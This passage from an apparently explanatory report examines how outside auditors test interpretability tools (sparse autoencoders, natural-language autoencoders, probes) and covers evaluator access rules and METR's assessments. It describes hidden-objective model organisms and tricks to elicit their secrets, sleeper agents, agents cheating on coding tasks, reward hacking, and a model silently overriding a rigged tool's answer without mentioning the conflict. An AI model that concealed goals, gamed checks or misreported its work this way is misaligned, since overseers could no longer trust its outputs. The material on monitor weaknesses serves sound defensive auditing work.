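Laboratories can also easily watch auditors who work on site. Measures under discussion in October 2026 included having laboratory employees observe the visiting teams and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, according to a Reuters story that The Indian Express published as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. In the same story, experts worried that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

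The weakest arrangement is for the developer to run its own tool and pass on the results. An auditor who receives NLA descriptions of a closed model depends on the developer to choose the layer, train the tool and select the excerpts. With little effort, the auditor can supply the transcripts without revealing which ones contain the behaviour, and ask for every description. These safeguards would expose a tool that can't distinguish transcripts with the behaviour from those without it, but not a tool that the developer had tuned to cases of that kind.

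### What outsiders can use now

Open-weight models require none of these permissions. Anyone with enough computing power can read and edit activations, compute gradients and fine-tune, although the original training data and earlier checkpoints are often unavailable. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope save testers the work of training SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, along with trained NLAs for popular open models, and visitors to Neuronpedia can sample descriptions from these NLAs without running anything themselves.

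Researchers can use shared model organisms to test tools against known answers. Sheshadri and colleagues released their Llama model, which conceals its objective, together with its training data. This provides two of the kinds of access listed in the table that commercial developers seldom give. Because some SAEs have succeeded in audits only after training on the organism's own data, they also tried a published SAE that Goodfire had made for the ordinary Llama model. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's responses, they found one that was also active where the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding film recommendations or pointless decimal places. But in the original model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether finding this feature would have led a team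 to the hidden objective.

The same release gives some reason to doubt that such results carry over to closed frontier models. Two black-box tricks had worked on the original Claude organism. Asking it to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples, and having it write the user's next message did so in 1.2%. On the Llama version, after its training in concealment, both rates fell to nearly zero. The Llama version also had a simpler training recipe, so the difference may not come from the underlying model. But if a result can disappear between two models built to have the same secret, we can't assume it will hold for a much larger model with different secrets.

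Failures on open models probably transfer to closed models somewhat better than successes do. If a tool can't find a planted behaviour in an open model with all the weights and data available, its maker needs a specific reason to expect it to do better on a closed one. A success on an open model is mainly a reason to ask for access to the closed model and repeat the test there.

### What rules and commitments require

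The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, calls for evaluation teams to have adequate access, including to activations and gradients "where appropriate", a phrase that gives developers considerable discretion. It also calls for independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After a model's release, the chapter's terms for outside evaluators are narrower. They cover the most capable version on the market, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers), but not activations.

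In the United States, the main commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. In the third of its four layers of controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's own monitoring works, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duty. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Neither the four layers nor the December deadlines include a right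 to activations, gradients or weights, so a company could apparently meet them with an auditor who sees only documents and outputs.

The most important terms are therefore in private contracts. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact material and they can publicly challenge the redactions. METR has the third tier, with employee-like access and similar publication rights. OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek approval over the full text of reports but does redact confidential information. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of one report, on an incident in which AI agents disrupted the Hugging Face platform, although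 the researchers maintained that the main conclusions stayed the same. The article also describes an open letter in which more than 200 researchers demand independent reviews, broad access to models and protection from retaliation.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's recent work shows that outside evaluators can get extensive access and still be unable to publish some of what they see. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let it test internal models and read their chains of thought. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to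 March 2026)* (2026) nevertheless states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

In the next assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They received training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible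 readings, so readers have to rely on its judgement far more than it thinks ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Those risks are real, but an outsider can't judge their size without seeing the details. METR's finances offer some reassurance about its judgement. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies do give it access and free use of their models.

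METR was studying the pace of research, but an auditor of an interpretability tool could face the same terms. The most useful thing to copy is METR's table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Before the work begins, an auditor could also negotiate the right to publish the success criterion, the number of prompts, the results for the random features and the rate of false alarms. Without these, readers can't tell whether the tool passed, and publishing them seems unlikely to help a competitor train a better model.

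## Testing whether features and their descriptions are accurate

An auditor who looks up a feature on Neuronpedia sees a short label, and much of what they do next depends on whether that label is right. Checking the label takes less work than many other tests because the tester only has to read activations.

### Scoring a description

Researchers usually test a feature's description by checking how well it predicts the feature's activations on other texts. In a typical version, used in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini writes each description from up to 15 strongly activating passages. A separate GPT-4o-mini, the judge, then receives the description and 100 test passages. Half of these activate the feature at various strengths, and the rest are random passages that don't. The judge predicts which passages activate the feature,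 and the score is the share of correct predictions. This method is called detection. In fuzzing, the judge instead decides whether one highlighted token activates the feature. In simulation, it predicts the activation strength at each token, which costs more and needs a stronger model.

The score falls if the judge flags passages that don't activate the feature or misses passages that do. Precision is the share of flagged passages that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating passages that the judge flags. In the earlier example, the feature is strongly active on French and weakly active on anything with accented letters. Suppose 20 of the 50 activating passages are in French and 30 are in Spanish or Portuguese. Given the label "French text", the judge flags only the 20 French passages. Precision is then 100% (20/20), but recall is 40% (20/50) and overall accuracy is 70%.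 If the tester had used only the most strongly activating passages, all of them would have been French and the label would have scored 100%.

A label can also be too broad. If the 50 random passages are all in English, the label "text in a foreign language" gets a perfect score. To expose the error, the tester can replace 30 of them with near misses, such as passages in Indonesian, which is normally written without accents. The judge flags these too, so precision falls to 50/80, or 62.5%, and accuracy to 70%. The two labels now have the same accuracy but opposite faults, so testers should report precision and recall separately.

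Many tests include no near misses, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that description scores depend disproportionately on recall, so broad descriptions can score well even when they are inaccurate. Using equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages also overstates precision. As with the lie detector, most flags can be wrong when the target is rare. For example, a judge that flags every activating passage and 2% of the others has a precision of 98% on a balanced test, but about 5% if only one passage in 1,000 activates the feature.

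A tester can also have a language model write texts from the description and check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that failed this test completely. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, but texts written from that description never activated it. Texts about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. Another feature had the label "third-person singular verbs" but actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper introduces a rival labelling method, so its examples show that such errors happen but not how often.

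### Testing features without descriptions

A tester can't tell from a low score whether the feature responds to unrelated texts or responds consistently but has a bad description. Paulo and Belrose (2026) therefore evaluate features without descriptions in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can distinguish texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if nobody can describe the difference.

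In their main test, intruder detection, the judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other features, which makes it somewhat harder to spot than a random passage. Highlighting marks the active tokens in the four passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. Guessing would identify the intruder 20% of the time.

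The authors did this task themselves for 105 features from SAEs trained on a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other four passages came from the top of the feature's range of strengths. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ones, so a strong language model can probably replace people for this task. The correlation was only 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model. Each feature's human score is rough because people saw only 10 to 20 trials per feature, and the standard error at 15 trials is about 12 percentage points.

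Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature means the same thing when it is weakly active. They gave the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, five passages that all activated the feature, with one drawn from a different part of its activation range, and asked it to find the odd one out. If a feature only indicated whether one concept was present, the judge would have to guess and would be right about 20% of the time. The judge found a weakly activating passage among four strong ones 51% of the time, so most features can't work that way. Some may represent a matter of degree, such as how angry a text is. But the judge found a strong passage among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, and it is hard to see why a feature that purely measured degree would produce that result.

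Among the older methods, fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with human intruder scores, but detection scores had a correlation of only 0.48. This matters when reading published scores because SAEBench uses a version of detection. Some of the gap is expected, because detection depends on the quality of the description as well as the feature. A method that takes less compute uses a small text-embedding model to check whether activating passages resemble one another. It reached a correlation of 0.78 with special training but only 0.42 without it. None of these methods replaces testing the description itself, since a perfectly interpretable feature can still have the wrong label.

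### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight metrics to help builders judge whether one SAE is better than another.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Core metrics | How few features are active at once, how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, and loss recovery |
| Automatic interpretability | How well a judge predicts a feature's activity from its description |
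| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier detects a concept, such as sentiment, from only one or a few features |
| Feature absorption | How often the feature for a first letter fails on words that start with that letter |
| Unlearning | How far suppressing features lowers accuracy on hazardous biology questions while leaving other subjects almost unaffected |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How far removing gender features corrects a classifier that has learned to confuse gender with profession |
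| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one class harms the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French |

SCR needs a little more explanation. The tester trains a classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, then removes the SAE features most associated with gender. Accuracy is measured on balanced data:

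SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (ideal accuracy − accuracy before)

The ideal accuracy is that of a classifier trained directly on profession. If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the ideal is 90%, the score is 0.5, because accuracy rose by 15 of the possible 30 points.

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that gains on proxy metrics, such as reconstruction at a given sparsity, do not reliably lead to gains on more practical ones. Their main example is the Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct each activation from progressively longer initial parts of its feature list, ending with the whole list. This encourages it to put general concepts first. In the post that launched the benchmark, also called *SAEBench* (2024, since updated), the team reports that large Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but did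 best on SCR, TPP, RAVEL and absorption. Designs that aimed to improve reconstruction were often hard to tell apart on the benchmark. However, two of the four metrics that favoured Matryoshka SAEs later proved unreliable, so the finding needs support from other evidence.

### Artificial data with known features

Some of that support comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*. They avoid the lack of a true feature list by making artificial activations from directions that they chose themselves:

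h = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a known feature direction, each c is that feature's strength (usually zero), and b is a constant offset. The standard version has 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on average, and each activation consists of 768 numbers. Some features tend to occur together. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

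The SAEs under test have 4,096 features and see only the activations. To score their directions, the benchmark pairs learned directions with true ones and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles. To score their activity, it treats each learned feature as a detector of the closest true feature and computes F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

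F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores despite poor reconstruction, as they had on SAEBench. Even so, their F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained with labels. SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once had higher recall but lower precision.

Matching Pursuit SAEs are the clearest example of why reconstruction can be a misleading measure of feature quality. They choose features one at a time, subtracting each from the activation before choosing the next. They reconstructed activations best but learned poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between the true directions, these SAEs reconstructed activations better, but their features matched the true ones less well.

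Every concept in this benchmark is a direction, so the possibility that real concepts aren't directions can't explain these SAEs' failures. The benchmark is still more useful for ruling out designs than for approving them because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede, nobody knows the right number of features or the right amount of overlap for a real model.

Korznikov and colleagues obtained much worse results from a more crowded setup, with 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions. When some features were far more frequent than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them frequent ones, and a Top-k SAE recovered 43%. When all features were equally frequent, the Top-k SAE recovered 99.9%, while a related design, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues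 argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. SynthSAEBench makes this doubtful, since SAEs find many true features in its data even though it adds correlations and hierarchies. The crowding probably explains much of the difference, because two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.04 in 768. The 7% to 9% therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate for real models.

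### An audit of SAEBench

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing called sae-probes. The audit consisted of three checks:

- Noise. Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds.
- Validity. Chanin compared scores with true quality for 35 SAEs trained on the artificial data, and added a perfect SAE built from the true features.
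- Discrimination. Chanin followed scores through training, first for four very different SAEs and then for four versions of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three seeds.

The noise check gives a simple rule for comparing two SAEs that have each been scored once. If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, the smallest difference to trust at 95% confidence is:

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

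The required difference is 0.008 for sae-probes with five features and 0.016 for automatic interpretability. For TPP with 50 features removed, it is 0.083, while the average score is only 0.094.

TPP also failed the other checks. With 50 or more features removed, its score fell during training for every SAE, as if training made them worse. With the standard ten removed, its correlation with true quality on the artificial data was −0.03. In a control test on features that the SAEs had no room to learn, the correlation should have been zero but was 0.42.

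SCR did better at its standard setting, with a correlation of 0.65. But the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones, and the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin varied the artificial data. With 500 features removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even at the standard setting, SCR fell during training for two of the four very different SAEs. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics.

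The remaining metrics can separate very different SAEs, but most cannot separate similar ones. Of 34 measurements, only seven showed differences between the Matryoshka versions that were clearly larger than chance would explain. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes, and one was RAVEL's combined score. On several others, a different version scored best for each of the three training seeds. The average correlation between the metrics' rankings also fell from 0.44 for the very different SAEs to 0.08 for the similar ones. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise found that standard interpretability metrics for SAEs on image models do not correlate with one another.

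Sae-probes was the most reliable metric overall, probably because it uses 113 datasets instead of five. Ordinary sparse probing tracked true quality fairly well, but most SAEs got nearly perfect scores on its easier tasks, which made them hard to rank.

Chanin couldn't check whether automatic interpretability and RAVEL measure what they are meant to, because the artificial features have no meaning in words and there is no language model to edit. Both metrics gave repeatable scores, but that doesn't show they are valid.

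### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues found a way to test those two metrics on real models. They trained SAEs in which some parts could not learn, and compared them with ordinary ones. If a metric really measures whether training has found the model's features, the handicapped SAEs should do much worse. There were three kinds:

- Frozen decoder. Each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, and the encoder learns when to use it.
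- Soft-frozen decoder. Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- Frozen encoder. The weights that decide which texts activate each feature stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per SAE and 500 million tokens of training text. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features. Explained variance is the same measure as the NLA reconstruction score, so a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

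| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one feature | Probing accuracy, five features | RAVEL editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the fourth evaluation, the description test, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7. Some features in the restricted SAEs had sensible labels, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a recognisable concept by chance.

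Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, but no single baseline does well on all four. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is far behind on editing, while the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. Across the models and layers they tested, trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-feature probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. With only three seeds per condition, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equal.

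The soft-frozen decoder isn't really random either. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and f a true feature at right angles to it. The direction

w = 0.8r + 0.6f

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the true feature, which is far more than chance would produce in an activation of 2,304 numbers. The encoder can also learn freely. Korznikov and colleagues did try a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31. The editing score then fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so this loophole doesn't explain everything.

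The experiment refutes the common inference that an SAE with good scores on these four evaluations must have found the model's own features. It doesn't show that trained SAEs find nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not SAEs as such. A well-tested label can also still be correct. A feature with random encoder weights may really respond to measurements and quantities, and a label saying so would correctly describe when the feature is active. But the label can't establish that measurements are one of the model's own features.

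Karvonen and colleagues got more encouraging results from a different control. They trained SAEs on a model with random weights, which has learned no concepts, and on the fully trained version of the same model. The SAEs for the trained model generally scored much higher on every metric except TPP, though the team warns that most of the metrics were designed to compare SAEs trained on the same model. The scores therefore seem to depend on what a model has learned, but they can't show that an SAE has divided it up correctly. Builders can use the frozen SAEs as a minimum standard, since clearly beating them is better evidence that a new design has learned something.

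### How an SAE's list of features goes wrong

An average score can also conceal specific faults, and each needs its own check.

Splitting means that several features share one concept, so an auditor who suppresses one of them leaves the others active. To detect it, SAEBench trains a classifier on the single best feature for a concept, then adds more features one at a time. An added feature counts as part of the split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

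Absorption leaves unexpected gaps in a feature. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can activate one feature instead of two by building the S direction into the "short" feature. If the two directions are at right angles and both have strength 1, using them separately adds 2λ to the sparsity penalty. A single combined direction of length 1 needs a strength of √2 and adds only 1.41λ, with the same reconstruction. The S feature then doesn't activate on "short", and might cover, say, 95% of words starting with S while missing an arbitrary 5%. A test on randomly chosen passages could easily overlook this. SAEBench trains a probe for the first letter and looks for words that the probe classifies correctly but the main S features miss. It counts a case as absorption if another active feature supplies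 at least 40% of the probe's signal.

Dead features never activate, so a tester can find them by counting activations over a large body of text. They waste space and can distort other metrics. In the first version of SAEBench, basic ReLU SAEs seemed to show less absorption than other designs. After the team improved its SAE training, the ReLU SAEs showed the most absorption. The team believes the earlier ones had looked good because so many of their features were dead.

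A tester can measure how much an SAE's features depend on the random seed by retraining it with a different seed and calculating the share of features that have a close match in the new SAE. Chanin cites earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which this share was only about 30%. A feature that appears in one run out of five may still help an auditor find a behaviour, but the auditor has little reason to call it one of the model's basic concepts.

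Finally, every SAE leaves a residue, h − ĥ, that its features don't explain. The fully trained SAE in the table misses about 15% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data suggest that the missing part may consist largely of rare features, which matters because the behaviours auditors look for are often rare. To check for a concept such as deception, a tester can train a probe for it on the residue alone. If the probe succeeds, the SAE has left out relevant information, and the absence of a "deception" feature is little evidence about whether the model represents deception.

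### False claims in natural-language descriptions

An NLA's description contains many claims, so a tester has to score them one by one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this and found that claims about themes are more reliable than claims about details. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims and judge each one against the text. Haiku sometimes made mistakes, though the researchers considered it generally reliable. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

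Claims that recurred across descriptions of the last ten tokens in each text were right more often. But repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because activations at neighbouring tokens contain much of the same information. An NLA that describes one activation incorrectly may make the same error on the next.

The half of the NLA that rebuilds activations from descriptions cannot reliably identify false claims. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to rely on. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found an even weaker signal after replacing one claim with a fluent falsehood. The altered description still matched the right activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original. The change increased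 the angle between the rebuilt and true activations by only 0.06 degrees, whereas substituting the description of a different activation increased it by almost 24 degrees. A description can therefore have a high reconstruction score even if it makes a false claim about what an auditor is checking.

Researchers disagree about how more training affects the accuracy of descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models and found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but included more unsupported details. Basing the training signal on distributions of possible activations, instead of single activations, kept most of the benefit and slowed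 the growth in unsupported details. The two teams used different models and ways of scoring claims, which may explain the disagreement. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that performance improves on all auditing tasks early in training but can fall on some of them if training continues for long. A tester should therefore score the exact version of the NLA that the auditor will use.

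All these results concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check, but claims about the model's reasoning need a different method. In one of Anthropic's tests, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that instead of the tool. To check, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate from gradients how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. They found features for "ends with 91" active while the model was still reading the problem, which supports the NLA's descriptions. But this evidence is only as reliable as the labels on those SAE features, so an auditor would have to test the labels too.

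## Testing probes and features as detectors

A feature with a correct label can still miss most of what an auditor needs it to catch. A detector converts an activation into a score and uses the score to make a decision, such as whether to send a session to a human reviewer. Testers evaluate the detector by counting its wrong decisions. The same procedure works for a probe, an SAE feature or a question put to an activation oracle, because each produces a number that testers can compare with a threshold.

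### Labels, splits and thresholds

Suppose a detector is meant to identify when an agent cheats on coding tasks. The tester should first define cheating, then have two people independently label a sample of sessions. If they disagree on one session in ten, the labels are too unreliable to distinguish a detector that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90%. The labels should also rest on evidence that the detector doesn't use, such as a log showing that the agent opened the answer file. If a language model labels the sessions by reading the transcripts, the test measures agreement with that model, and any cheating that the detector finds but the model missed counts as an error.

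Splitting examples by source is safer than the common practice of shuffling them all and holding out a fifth for the final test. If most of the cheating sessions come from one benchmark and most of the honest ones from another, a probe that only detects the benchmark will also do well on the shuffled held-out fifth. To split by source, testers train the probe on some benchmarks and test it on others, each of which contains both honest and cheating sessions. They can rotate which sources to leave out, and should report the worst result as well as the average.

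Anthropic ran a demanding version of this test on its "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. It trained its probes on generic pairs of examples in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The pairs contained nothing about the triggers or the bad behaviour, yet the probes had AUROCs above 99%. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google DeepMind's work detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, finds that probes need diverse training data to generalise broadly. Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve, an automated system, to search for better probe designs. Because such a search can try far more designs than a person would, keeping a final test set untouched becomes more important.

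The tester should choose the threshold on separate data, then apply it unchanged to the held-out sources. One way is to decide how many false alarms the reviewers can handle, say one per 1,000 honest sessions, and set the threshold at the score that only that share of honest sessions exceeds. With 10,000 honest sessions, only ten score above the threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be 50% higher. A high AUROC can occur even when the threshold fails on the held-out sources. If every score on a new benchmark is two points higher than before, the detector may flag every honest session and still have an AUROC of 1 because it ranks every cheating session above every honest one.

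Control labels test whether the probe could have got its score without learning about cheating. The tester gives each coding task a random label, shared by every session of that task, and retrains the probe. With 5,000 numbers per activation, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels on 1,000 training examples. If the retrained probe also gets 85% on new sessions of the same tasks, it has learned to recognise the tasks, and a score of 92% with the real labels is much weaker evidence that the probe detects cheating. On tasks not in its training data, its accuracy with random labels should be about 50%.

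### Comparison at equal cost

Evaluators also need to compare a probe with methods that use only the transcript. The simplest is a text classifier trained on the same examples. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the test gives no reason to think that looking inside the model helps. The other obvious baseline is a language model used to judge whether the agent cheated in each transcript.

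A separate model used as a judge may be more accurate than a probe, but it needs much more compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes detected jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. If the main model had 70 billion parameters, that classifier would have 1.4 billion and need roughly 2.8 billion operations per token. A probe that reads an activation of 5,000 numbers needs only about 10,000 operations, because the main model has already computed the activation. Retraining only the main model's final layer worked better than the probes and outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the main model's size.

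Any useful judge costs more to run than a probe, so a fair test compares having the judge read random sessions with having it read sessions chosen by a probe, on the same budget. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions involve cheating, and there is enough money for the judge to read 1,000. A random 1,000 will include about one case of cheating. The 1,000 sessions scored highest by a probe with an AUROC of 0.91 will include about 33, assuming that the scores of honest and cheating sessions follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, this probe misses two thirds of the cheating if it may flag only 1% of honest sessions, so a high AUROC can make a detector look better than it is.

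*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that pairing probes with prompted language models gave the best accuracy while using little compute. These findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in Gemini. They support using probes as a first filter, but don't show that probes can replace the language model.

### SAE features against ordinary probes

An SAE probe is a classifier trained on feature strengths, often only a few of them, instead of on the activation. The SAE computes those strengths from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they leave out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. An SAE probe can therefore outperform a probe trained on the activation only if this restriction helps, for instance by keeping the classifier from fitting chance patterns in a small or noisy dataset.

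Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They made the task harder in four ways: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best of several ordinary methods, then repeated the choice with SAE probes added to the options. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve results. This design is fairer than comparing one SAE probe with one linear probe, because it measures what SAE probes add for someone who already has the standard methods.

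In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on one safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on prompts unlike those in the training data, and SAE probes did worse. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

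Neither result is surprising, since probes trained with labels also beat SAEs on artificial data. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also concludes that SAE features generally failed to beat simpler methods in practical work, including lie detection.

The main exception comes from a vendor, Goodfire, which worked with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The team couldn't train on real customers' personal data, so it trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones, which is a hard and realistic test. It reports that SAE probes generalized to the real messages much better than other probes did, and performed about as well as language-model judges at far lower cost. But *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*,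 a set of notes on a podcast with two Goodfire staff, lists personal information, hallucination and harmful intent as areas where SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations. The advantage at Rakuten may therefore depend on details such as how the synthetic messages differed from real ones.

Goodfire's more recent *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an ordinary direction whose activation accompanies reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring system without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers found the direction by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic code examples, a method many researchers also use for steering. The internet texts that activated it most included a passage about computers designed to do well only on speed tests and another about a network that hid information it would need later.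 These examples suggest that the direction isn't specific to code, but they come from the top of its range and so can't show what moderate scores mean.

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test the wrong thing, because an SAE, unlike a probe, supplies candidate concepts without labels. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) is the best example. OpenAI fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad answers, such as incorrect advice about car maintenance, and found that they also misbehaved in other areas. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model listed robbing a bank first. The researchers compared SAE features before and after this training and found a group that had become more active, which they called "misaligned persona" features. Steering with one of these features strongly influenced the misbehaviour.

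The team probably could not have labelled examples of a "misaligned persona" in advance. But they already knew that the models misbehaved, and they had a good and a bad version to compare. An auditor with one model and no suspicion would have a much harder search. Subtracting the two versions' average activations would also have produced a direction without any labels for the persona, so a fair test of the SAE would include that method. Still, the reply is right that poor detection scores don't settle whether SAEs are useful for discovery. Once an auditor has found a concept, they can collect examples of it and train an ordinary probe to detect it.

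### Why balanced accuracy says little about monitoring

As with the lie detector built from SAE features, most of a monitor's alerts can be wrong when bad sessions are rare. Let d be the share of bad sessions that the monitor catches, f the share of good sessions that it wrongly flags, and b the share of all sessions that are bad. The share of alerts that are correct is then:

precision = db / (db + f(1 − b))

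Take a monitor that catches 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 8.7% of good ones. On a balanced test, it is right about 93% of the time. How many of its alerts are correct depends almost entirely on how common bad sessions are:

| Share of sessions that are bad | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

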